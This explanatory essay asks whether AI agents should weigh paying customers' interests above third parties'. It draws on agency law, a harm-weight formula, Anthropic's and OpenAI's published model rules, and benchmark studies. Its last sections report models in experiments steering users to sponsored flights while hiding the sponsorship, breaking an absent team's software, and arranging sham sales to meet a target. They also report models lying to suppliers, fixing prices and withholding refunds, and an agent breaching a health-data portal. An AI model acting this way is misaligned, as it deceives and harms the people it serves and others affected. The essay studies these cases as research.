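# Should AI agents give paying customers priority over third parties?

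## What does it mean for an AI agent to put paying customers first?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions with real effects, such as sending a message, buying a ticket, editing a record or driving a car. A chatbot that only answers questions leaves any action to the reader. Companies sell agents by subscription or by the trip, or fund them with advertising, and people who pay for an agent expect it to work for them. Its actions also affect people who have paid nothing. An agent that books the last table in a restaurant leaves someone else without one, and a driverless taxi shares the road with cyclists who never hired it. "Putting paying customers first" can mean quite different things for these other people, from waiting longer for a reply than subscribers do to having their safety given less weight.

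*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its ability to perceive its surroundings and act on them in pursuit of a goal, with some autonomy. In one example, a user asks for a better mobile phone contract. The agent fetches offers from a price-comparison website, picks one, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges payment of the cancellation fee from the user's bank account.

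Agency in this sense comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that a system may have more or less of, including planning, learning and autonomy, and rank a robot vacuum cleaner low. A driverless taxi has much more agency. The passenger names a destination and the car works out the rest, because dictating every manoeuvre would be impractical and there is no time to ask in an emergency. The customer may therefore never choose, or even see, how the agent treats other people along the way.

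### A booking, a cancellation and a complaint

Suppose Ana pays a monthly fee for an assistant app. She asks it to book a table for Friday, cancel her gym membership and complain to the city about a missed rubbish collection. Products like this are already on sale. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) mentions Pine AI and Google's "Ask for Me". Pine AI, where Li works, has an agent that negotiates bills, cancels subscriptions and makes complaints by phone. "Ask for Me" calls small businesses to ask about prices and availability.

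Ana is the agent's principal, the person whose instructions it follows and on whose behalf it acts. The operator is the company behind the app, which built the product on a developer's AI model and wrote the agent's standing instructions. A third party is anyone other than the principal whom the agent's actions affect. Here they include the restaurant, the gym, the city, the couple who wanted the same table and the neighbours whose complaints now wait behind Ana's. The couple and the neighbours are also bystanders, because they have no dealings with the agent.

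"Principal" and "third party" come from the law of agency, the body of rules for people who act on behalf of others. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, set out how it works among humans. One person agrees to act for another and under the other's control, and from then on owes that person a duty of loyalty: everything the agent does in the role must be for the principal's benefit. An agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000 may not pocket the difference. Riedl and Desai warn against treating software as a legal agent in the full sense, since it cannot face fines or prison, but they think the old rules show what is missing from the new systems. (An operator can be a principal too; OpenAI's rulebook for its models, as they describe it, ranks the operator's instructions above the user's.)

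Agency law also protects third parties, though mainly the ones who do business with the agent. A seller can hold the principal to a contract that the agent had authority to make, and can sue an agent who went beyond that authority. The couple without a table have no contract to enforce. Like them, people who need a remedy are often not the ones who gave the agent permission to act. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found the same gap in protection in the records of AI systems. Effects on third parties were plain in 30 of the items it examined, yet the people affected rarely got notice of what the agent had done or a way to challenge it.

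### What the money might buy

Most obviously, Ana's fee might buy better or faster service, such as a more capable model, quicker answers, or an agent that keeps working overnight. If the operator has spare computing power, nobody else loses by this. A free user who waits longer for a reply gets a worse product and may resent it, but Ana's agent has done nothing to them.

Advocacy is different because it has an opponent. Li and Shi give the example of a woman selling a used car. She asks $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and she tells her agent not to reveal that figure or how keen she is to sell. The buyer asks for the lowest price she would take. An agent that helps whoever is talking to it would answer "$12,000" and fail her. A loyal agent would keep quiet, and the buyer may end up paying more. That loss is real, but the buyer knows that the agent represents the seller, and can walk away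 or bring an agent too. Even in advocacy, Li and Shi test for more than loyalty to the principal. An agent also loses points on their benchmark for naming the other witnesses to an incident, however well it has guarded its principal's own secrets.

Payment might also buy first claim on something scarce. Jackson (2026) reports in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* that in New York in August 2026, the restaurant booking service Resy banned an entrepreneur whose agent had searched for a table at one steakhouse hundreds of times an hour. Jackson adds that so much searching probably requires a premium subscription. At that level, better service for one diner reduces other diners' chances of getting a table. Restaurants are also affected, and Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) describes British operators struggling to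 manage automated requests just as Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the country.

Places in a queue are scarce in the same way, and people may be queuing for things they need more than dinner. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in requests to a public service. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed a 55% rise in their 2025 caseload largely to AI-generated claims. The evidence consists of judgments by people close to the services, and Schmitz and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from it. In nearly all the cases, a person used AI to write the text and did the rest by hand. But it is easy to see how AI could slow a service. An official needs time to read a complaint even if Ana sent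 it with no effort, and everyone behind her has to wait longer. A fee would be the quickest remedy, but it may keep out people who cannot afford it.

The last possibility is that the agent gives less weight to harm to others, so that an injury to its customer counts for more than the same injury to somebody else. This is separate from giving the customer more of the operator's computing power, a better bargainer, or an earlier place in line, since an agent could provide all of these and still count everyone's injuries equally. The duty of loyalty does not clearly settle whether an agent should weigh injuries unequally. Riedl and Desai describe loyalty as maximising benefit to the principal "above all else", but they make an exception for acts that break the law, and their cases concern shopping, where the stake is usually a price.

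### The customer is not always the one served

An agent's paying customer may not be its principal, meaning someone whose instructions it follows. Ana is both when she pays for her own assistant. If she uses a free version funded by advertisers, she is still the principal, but the advertisers are the paying customers. If her employer buys the assistant for its staff, the employer pays and Ana makes the requests, and the agent may have to answer to both. A child riding in a robotaxi uses the service without paying for it.

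Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that a user asks to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn of the lower offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. "Put paying customers first" is unclear in such a case because it could mean favouring the user, and spending $425, or favouring the seller behind the deal, and spending $450. Gabriel and colleagues point out that every relationship between a person and an AI system also involves the developer, whose goals may or may not match the user's.

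### The harm weight

A short formula makes the idea of counting some people's harm for less exact. Let r(customer) be the risk of injury that an action puts on the customer and r(third party) the risk that it puts on someone else. The agent adds them up as

R = r(customer) + w × r(third party)

and picks the action with the lower R. The number w is the harm weight. At w = 1 the agent counts both people's injuries in full, and at w = 0 it ignores the third party.

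The idea has a precedent in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues gave simulated agents "caring coefficients", numbers that multiply the agent's own reward and the expected future welfare of others. An agent with a coefficient of 1 for itself and 0 for others pursued its task without regard to anyone else, while an agent with 0 for itself served only the others. The method allows a separate coefficient for each person, so a designer could in principle give paying customers and third parties different coefficients.

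Suppose a robotaxi must choose between two manoeuvres. Option A gives the passenger a 1% risk of injury and a cyclist 3%. Option B gives the passenger 2% and the cyclist 1%. The figures are invented, and the example assumes all injuries are equally bad, but the choice is realistic. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that automated vehicles can shift risk among road users, and *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compares "selfish" and "ethical" software for doing so.

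| Harm weight w | R for option A | R for option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | B |
| 0.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | tie |
| 0.2 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | A |

The two options tie at a harm weight of 0.5 because option A lowers the passenger's risk by one percentage point and raises the cyclist's by two. Below that weight, the agent picks A. Over 100 such encounters, the expected injuries are one passenger and three cyclists under A, and two passengers and one cyclist under B, so A protects passengers but injures four people instead of three. In general, an agent with harm weight w will accept up to 1/w expected injuries to third parties to spare its customer one, which is two at w = 0.5 and ten at w = 0.1.

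A discount can also be present without changing the agent's choice. At w = 0.6 the taxi still picks B, as it would at full weight. It would choose differently only in a closer case, such as one where sparing the passenger one point meant one and a half more for the cyclist. A single choice therefore shows only a range of possible values for w.

Adding risks together is a choice, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried a rule that counts only the outcome for whoever is worst off. A similar rule for the taxi would compare the larger of the two weighted risks under each option. At full weight it also favours B, with 2 against 3, but it switches to A at any weight below two-thirds. The same discount can therefore change the choice under one rule but not under another.

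### Harmed, or merely not helped?

The formula depends on people agreeing about what counts as harm. They probably agree that a cyclist in hospital has been harmed, but they may disagree about whether Ana's agent harmed the couple who wanted her table or just failed to leave it for them. The answer depends on what would have happened without the agent. The couple would have got the table if Ana had forgotten to book, but not if she had rung the restaurant herself at the same moment. This is the baseline problem. A loss is a loss only in comparison with some alternative, and people can reasonably choose different alternatives.

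*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm by comparison. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than an alternative act could have brought about, and that falls below a default level of wellbeing. The second condition separates harming from not helping. A man who thinks of giving his golf clubs to a friend but keeps them has not harmed the friend, who had no reason to expect any. If the friend is his caddy and has received a set every season for years, the default is higher, and keeping the clubs does count as harm. Similarly, a customer who doesn't tip harms the waiter in the United States, but perhaps not in Europe. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for setting the default, and think it an advantage that their definition shows where people disagree.

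Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm against a default action instead of a default level of wellbeing. Beckers and colleagues object that an agent that takes the default action can then never do harm, even when a doctor follows the guidelines and the drug sets off a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Likewise, if the taxi's standard manoeuvre were the one that protects the passenger, the taxi would not count as having harmed the cyclist it hit.

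Engineers run into the problem when they try to train agents to avoid damage. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested several baselines for measuring damage in small simulated worlds. When they penalised any irreversible departure from the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it. When they compared the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, it rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. The agent did neither when they compared each action with doing nothing at that step and took delayed effects into account.

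For the robotaxi, a baseline can have the same effect as a discount. Suppose an ordinary taxi with a human driver would have put the cyclist at a 3% risk, and the agent counts only the risk it adds above that level, while counting the passenger's risk in full. Option A then adds nothing for the cyclist and scores 1. Option B makes the cyclist safer than the baseline but gets no credit for that, and scores 2. The agent picks A even with w set at 1, and over 100 encounters the expected number of injured cyclists is three instead of one.

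## What do AI developers tell their agents about people who are not customers?

A company could deliberately build a harm weight into its agent, or the agent could acquire one in training without anyone choosing it. The rules that developers publish for their models cannot rule out the second possibility, but they show what the developers want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models, and Anthropic uses it to train them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) serves a similar purpose for the models behind ChatGPT and the products that other businesses build on them. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI replaced that version with one reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as described,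 and OpenAI repeats the admission in the new version, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI, like Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, have usage policies that set rules for what customers may do with a model. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are written for the model itself, so they are better sources on how an agent should treat third parties.

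### Ten tables for one dinner

Both companies tell their models not to help with a bombing, whoever is paying, so a small, lawful harm is a better test of these documents than a serious one. Suppose Ana has friends visiting on Friday and doesn't know what they will want to eat. She tells her agent to book a table for eight o'clock at ten restaurants, and to cancel nine of the bookings at seven. None of the restaurants charges for cancelling, and no law forbids the plan.

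If an empty table costs a restaurant $60, and each restaurant has an even chance of filling the table in the last hour, the nine cancellations cost the restaurants an average of $270 in total. If the extra choice is worth $30 to Ana, the plan does nine times as much harm as good, and an agent that compared the two would go ahead only if its harm weight were below one ninth. These figures are invented, and they leave out the diners who found the restaurants full. The harm is easy to overlook because each restaurant expects to lose only $30, no more than Ana gains, so an agent that considered the restaurants one at a time might see nothing wrong.

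### Whose instructions count, and whose interests

Anthropic tells Claude to follow instructions from its principals (Anthropic, operators and users) but to consider the interests of a larger group that includes third parties. When Claude books a table for a user, for example, the restaurant cannot give Claude orders. If the restaurant's website asks for one booking per party, Claude should treat the request as information, not as a command. The request still matters because it shows what the restaurant has and hasn't agreed to.

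Anthropic ranks the parties Claude takes instructions from, and usually gives operators more trust than users. Askell and colleagues say the ranking reflects each party's role, responsibility and accountability. An operator has accepted Anthropic's usage policies and is responsible for how people use Claude on its platform. A subscriber and a free user of the same app have the same role, so by this reasoning they rank equally.

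Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, but should not represent its interests. If Claude were selling a used car for someone, it could keep private the lowest price the seller would accept, because Anthropic allows it to withhold information. It could not invent a rival bidder, because Anthropic wants Claude to "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with.

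When a customer's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Anthropic wants Claude to act in whatever way is "most beneficial", like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. Doing what is most beneficial and following a safety code are different standards. A contractor follows the code without weighing the client's wishes against the danger to the neighbours, and does as the client asks where no code applies. No such code covers Ana's ten tables, so an agent acting like the contractor would book them all, while one looking for the most beneficial action would probably book two or three.

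Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic sets seven absolute prohibitions, on things like helping to make weapons of mass destruction, but none of them applies to booking a restaurant. For nearly everything else, Claude has to weigh the benefits and drawbacks and make a judgment.

### What makes a harm weigh more

Askell and colleagues list eight things that affect how much weight Claude should give to a possible harm. Here is how they might apply to Ana's plan:

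| Factor | The nine cancelled tables |
|---|---|
| Probability | At least one table will almost certainly stay empty |
| Difference that Claude's help makes | Ana could ring ten restaurants herself, but might not bother |
| Severity, and whether the harm is reversible | Small, but the restaurant cannot get the evening back |
| Breadth | Nine restaurants, and the diners they turned away |
| Whether Claude is the direct cause | Claude makes and cancels the bookings itself |
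| Consent | The restaurants accept cancellations, but perhaps not planned ones |
| Claude's share of responsibility | Ana gave the order, but did not deceive Claude about it |
| Vulnerability of those involved | A small restaurant may feel the loss more than a chain |

Anthropic's list of factors includes neither payment nor being a customer. The closest factor is consent, which is a reason not to give strangers' interests less weight. A user can accept a risk to herself, for example by asking for information that could harm only her, but a bystander has not accepted any risk. Anthropic also includes "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" among the values that Claude should weigh.

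The list is not exhaustive, however, because Askell and colleagues say only what the relevant factors "include", and they leave Claude a lot of room for judgment. The benefits that Claude should weigh against a harm also include an action's economic value and the indirect benefit to Anthropic when Claude is useful to users and operators. In the restaurant example, counting Ana's $30 nine times would have the same effect as counting the restaurants' $270 at one ninth. Nothing in the constitution calls for this, and Anthropic tells Claude not to favour the company's own interests when deciding how to help people. But anyone checking an agent for a hidden discount would have to look at how it counts benefits as well as harms.

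Anthropic's text could easily support either refusing Ana's plan for the ten tables or reluctantly helping with it. Anthropic asks Claude to take care with actions that are legal but moderately harmful to third parties, which fits the plan if nine small losses add up to a moderate one. But Anthropic also does not want Claude to refuse reasonable requests over unlikely harms or to lecture people, and it warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. The warning about unlikely harms barely applies here, because the plan is likely to harm the restaurants.

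The answer also depends on whose idea the plan was. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody asked it to take, and compares it to a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than for doing so on the client's instructions. Claude would likewise be more to blame for holding ten tables if Ana had only asked for somewhere good to eat on Friday.

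Honesty sets a firmer limit. If a restaurant asks on the phone whether the party is definitely coming, Claude cannot say yes. The limit is less clear when the agent books through a website and nobody asks. A booking normally implies that the customer plans to turn up, but reasonable people could disagree about whether clicking a button deceives anyone.

Anthropic also prefers Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task, as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through. That advice suits this case because an agent that booked all ten tables and then became unwilling to cancel the extras would leave nine restaurants waiting for guests who never came.

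### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI starts from authority. The Model Spec sorts instructions into five levels, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

1. Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
2. System rules come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products.
3. Developer instructions come from the business that builds on the model, which is the operator in the terms used here.
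4. User instructions come from the person using the product.
5. Guidelines are defaults that give way even to hints from the context.

Text from a website has no authority of its own, so a restaurant's request for one booking per party is again only information.

OpenAI wants the model to obey users and operators unless a request falls into a specific category that calls for refusal or a safer, partial answer. The root rules mostly forbid the model from contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm, breaking the law or undermining the chain of command. Leaving a table empty does none of these things, so the model may push back politely, as a conscientious employee would, but should respect the user's final decision.

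A root rule against the model pursuing goals of its own forbids it from seeking revenue for OpenAI or trying to sell people upgrades for OpenAI's benefit. In OpenAI's example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should say that the free plan may well be enough. An agent that took less care of strangers because subscribers bring in revenue would break this rule. The rule does not stop an operator from pursuing its own revenue, and OpenAI gives the example of a shop whose agent steers customers towards the shop's products.

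Under the same rule, the model should not act as an enforcer of laws or morality, so Ana's agent should not warn the restaurants about her. It also should not set out to benefit humanity unless someone instructs it to. But OpenAI does ask the model to consider what third parties would plausibly want when it interprets instructions, along with the wishes of users, operators and OpenAI itself. If Ana had said "keep our options open for Friday", her agent could reasonably take that to mean two or three tables, but it has much less room to interpret "book ten and cancel nine at seven".

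The most direct protection for strangers is a rule about side effects, which is a root rule in the 2025 version. The agent should keep its actions in proportion to the task and prefer approaches that are "minimally disruptive" to users and non-users and, if possible, easy to reverse. This would count against an agent that held ten tables when Ana had asked for one. But when Ana asks for ten, the bookings are the task itself, not a side effect. The preference for reversible actions could even make things worse for the restaurants, because it favors tables Ana can cancel for free over tables with a deposit, which would have covered the restaurant's loss.

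Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both give an agent reasons not to go ahead if it thinks of the ten-table plan by itself. Their guidance differs when Ana explicitly asks for the plan. Claude has to weigh the restaurants' losses against her convenience and may decline. A model following OpenAI's 2025 rules may tell her that the plan is unfair to the restaurants, but if she insists, it should generally go ahead.

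### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI seems to give strangers more attention in the principles of its new Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Another of the five values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI also added a default to follow relevant social norms. Most people would probably agree that you shouldn't reserve tables you don't expect to use, so Ana's agent has a new reason to hesitate before booking them.

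The rule on side effects, however, became weaker. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the ranking of instructions was much the same, but OpenAI had moved this rule from root level to user level. Users can explicitly override a user-level rule, and so can operators, whose instructions rank above those of users. On paper, Ana could now tell her agent to disregard disruption to anyone else, or the company behind the app could give that instruction for all its customers. Other rules, such as those against breaking the law, would still apply.

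Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment by Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. That seems right for the ten tables, since Ana could already make the bookings part of the task. It is less convincing for effects she never thought about. Suppose her agent calls a busy restaurant forty times in an hour to check whether a table has come free. Under the old version, a general instruction to ignore inconvenience to others would have conflicted with a root rule, but under the new one, the instruction can override what is now a default.

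Two of Mowshowitz's other criticisms bear on third parties. When OpenAI removed what it called style guidance, it cut back a section that told the model to love humanity. Mowshowitz objects that caring about people is not a matter of style. He also complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach the model little about hard cases. The ten tables would make a better example, because an agent cannot both follow Ana's instructions and spare the restaurants.

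In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants, or what society should choose, puts its own judgment in place of theirs. A defender of the Model Spec could extend this argument to the restaurants. They can charge for late cancellations, and a city can pass a law against hoarding tables, so perhaps an agent should leave the matter to them. This argument is weaker for the couple a restaurant turned away, because they can't set its booking terms.

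### Adding up small losses

Ana's agent sees only her request, which does little harm to nine restaurants. If 1,000 customers did the same on one evening, their agents would cancel 9,000 tables. Because so many people send Claude similar messages, Askell and colleagues suggest that it imagine 1,000 users sending the same one and choose its response as a policy for all of them. They use this exercise mainly to deal with bad intentions. If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most are curious or want to be safe, so Claude should answer. In Ana's case, all 1,000 customers mean well, and the harm comes from their numbers. The exercise still works, but Claude has to add up the effects of the requests instead of guessing at the motives behind them.

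Giving more people access to agents would not solve the problem. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues for AI that many people can use, so that the benefits do not go only to a few. That would help the couple who lost their table to Ana, since they could send an agent too. But if 100 parties each held ten tables, they would take up 1,000 tables for 100 dinners, which would leave restaurants worse off even though diners would be on more equal terms.

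Anthropic says it can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal, and it reserves the right to give Claude more specific guidelines on that basis. It could, for example, limit how many restaurant tables Claude holds for one party on one evening. An operator could set the same limit for its own app, though its customers might prefer a rival app without one.

Anthropic says that it may publish some of these guidelines and use others mainly in training, so restaurant owners might never see a rule that affected them. Even the published constitution is not easy for outsiders to read. Yuval Shany, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, criticises Anthropic for assuming that the public would not want the details of something that affects them so directly, and argues that it should have produced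 a more accessible version. Anthropic says it wrote the document primarily for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility, and it offers a summary in a blog post.

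## What do AI agents do when a customer's gain is someone else's loss?

Developers' published rules describe how an agent should behave, so researchers study actual behavior by putting agents in situations where one party gains at another's expense and counting their choices. No published experiment appears to have varied only whether the person harmed was a paying customer. In the several that come close, either something else changes along with the payment or nobody pays. This is partly because most agent benchmarks include only one person, the user, as Li and Shi point out, so the agent never has to choose between the user and someone else.

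### When a sponsor pays and the user loses

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants for a travel company. A user asked for a flight, and the model had information on an ordinary one and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much and earned the company a commission. The company's instructions encouraged the model to favour sponsored airlines but did not require it. The researchers ran 100 trials of each model for every combination of reasoning setting and type of user.

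All but five of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In a version where the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended the loan 71% of the time.

So the models often favoured the sponsor over the user who had asked for help. But the experiment combined payment with an instruction, so a model might have favoured the sponsor only because the operator asked it to, and might do the same for an airline that paid nothing. Wu and colleagues also varied the commission between 1%, 10% and 20%, which comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Most models responded to how much the more expensive ticket would hurt the user, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission.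 That suggests the request mattered more than the amount, although a model that already recommends the sponsor nearly every time has little room to react to a higher commission.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose occupations suggested privilege and 49% of those whose occupations suggested disadvantage. An agent that counted everyone's losses in full could still recommend the more expensive, sponsored ticket more often to rich travellers, because an extra $300 hurts them less than it hurts poor ones. This explanation fits less well with what the models did when users could not afford the flights. When users had enough for the cheap ticket only, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time, apparently because they inferred that no sale would follow. When users could afford neither, the figure rose to 31%, though buying the expensive ticket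 would have left them deeper in debt.

Users would often have had trouble noticing this. In a separate test, the user had already picked an unsponsored flight, and models that brought up a sponsored one anyway left out the sponsorship about 65% of the time. They did not lie about prices or flight times. Operators could not reliably fix the problem by telling the model to act only for the customer. Many models improved under that instruction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often favoured the sponsor in more than 90% of cases.

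### What it costs to swerve

In the flight experiment, only the agent's own users lost out. The most careful measurements of harm to bystanders so far involve animals. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine models in charge of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. From time to time a tractor stopped in front of an animal, and the model had to choose between driving over it, which used no extra fuel, swerving, or leaving the pasture. Swerving usually used 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200. There was enough fuel to spare every animal and still bring in the whole crop.

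Hitting a rock carried a 10-unit penalty, and all nine models avoided the rocks almost perfectly, so they evidently understood the controls. Whether they avoided the animals depended heavily on one line in the briefing. In one version, the crew's score included its "morality", a deliberately undefined term. The other version omitted that line.

| Model | Animals driven over, morality mentioned | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
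|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5, the ninth model, drove over 17.8% of the animals when the briefing mentioned morality. There is no comparable figure for the other condition because the model's reasoning failed to switch on there.

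One sentence in the prompt can change how much weight a model appears to give to harm, so this table doesn't establish a fixed weight for any model. Even routine operating instructions, which make up much of what operators tell real agents, affected the results. When Brazilek and colleagues removed four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, Sonnet 5's rate fell to about 3% and Gemini's to about 4%. The rates stayed low when neutral filler of the same length replaced those lines, so the drop came from losing their content rather than from shortening the briefing.

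Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it used 8, as an agent would if it gave the animals some weight, but not unlimited weight. In about a fifth of encounters, swerving used no extra fuel, but some models still drove on. An agent that gave the animal any weight would have swerved. Brazilek and colleagues attribute these cases to nonchalance rather than cruelty.

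Who owned the animal may have mattered too. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points, and killed boars more often than pigs. The briefing did not say that the farm owned any of the animals, but a pig on a farm usually belongs to the farmer, who is the agent's principal. Brazilek and colleagues think the models were partly protecting property. If so, the difference is an early sign that agents give the same injury more weight when the customer bears the loss.

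The simulation also had a human third party, a neighbour whose corn was nearer to the barn. Every model took some of the neighbour's crop. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took a little over a third, and the others took more than half. Mentioning morality saved most of the animals but made no significant difference to how much corn the models took. One possible explanation is that the tractor stopped and the model was given a description of the animal before deciding, whereas the corn was just one more destination on a list. The models may also have read the list as permission to take the corn.

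### Favours at an absent team's expense

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) looked at people who were easier for the agents to overlook than the animals were. Pairs of agents worked on shared software, each with its own task and its own files. If one agent needed a change to the other's file, it was supposed to ask a reviewer. Then the reviewer became unavailable. The file's owner could still make the change as a favour, and nothing rewarded or punished it for doing so. In some tasks, the obvious change would break software belonging to a third team, which was absent and couldn't object, but there was always a safe way to make the change.

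Agents did at least one favour in 59% of the runs, and 44% of the favours on trap tasks broke the absent team's software. Up to 75% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's favours on trap tasks caused damage, compared with at most 1.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's. Claude did favours less often but usually found the safe version.

The other agents may have discounted the absent team's losses, or they may not have known about them. The damage looks the same in both cases, but the remedies are different. Choudhury and colleagues tried several remedies with the GPT model in their set. An automatic report that traced broken software to the change responsible cut the harmful share of favours from 44% to 21%, while the agents did even more favours than before. A penalty for harmful favours cut the share to 24%, partly because the agents became less willing to help at all. The success of the reports suggests that a good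 part of the harm came from agents not knowing about the losses.

Rules about asking for favours were much less effective. When Choudhury and colleagues told the agents to send requests only to the reviewer, owners still read the requests in the shared channel and often acted on them without being asked. The share that did damage stayed at 44%. Telling agents to edit only the files their own tasks required stopped the favours completely.

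Deployed agents can also harm outsiders. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The people who depend on Medicare were not the agent's customers, but a single breach cannot show whether the agent would have been more careful with customers' data.

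### Agents in business

An agent that runs a business has a stronger motive to shift losses onto others. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) built a small coffee market with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, all run by models told to maximise their own net income. The model under test ran one of the roasters for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the most money, about $15,900, partly by driving down its suppliers' prices. On average, it offered farmers 15% less than they asked, and it ended up paying around $4 a kilogram, while other models paid between $5 and $7. Sugiura and colleagues describe its lead as largely a transfer from the farms. The farmers are third parties here, but their loss is the kind that any good negotiator causes, and they were free to refuse. None of the tested models did anything that Sugiura and colleagues counted as misconduct.

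The results changed when both roasters were given a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days and told they would lose the job if they missed it. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed to its rival that they sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each firm would book $30,000 in revenue without doing any real business. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra went along with such a scheme in all three runs, as did Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in two, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time. Each pair had only three runs, and if two models were equally likely to accept, a split of three to none would still turn up one time in ten.

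A sham sale harms the people who rely on the accounts, including the board that set the target. An agent can therefore cheat its own principal while meeting the target it was given. Outsiders may lose as well. In one run with a profit target instead of a revenue target, a roaster turned away orders from both retailers to avoid using up the overpriced beans on its books. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated trades.

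Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, has found more ordinary dishonesty in its vending-machine simulations. In the standard version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs one machine for a simulated year. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete for the same customers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. This went against the supplier's interests and Anthropic's own rule on honesty. In some of Andon Labs' other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

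Newer models sometimes behave better than earlier ones and sometimes worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models fixed prices, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and less often. But Claude Opus 5 again invented rival quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs.

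These acts have different victims, and counting misdeeds doesn't show this. A cartel costs customers money. An agent that breaks a truce betrays its competitors but may lower prices for everyone buying a drink. The refund cases are the most relevant to the question of payment, because the people who didn't get refunds were paying customers. But they had paid the business, and the agent was working for its owner. Being customers didn't protect them when the agent's score depended on keeping their money.

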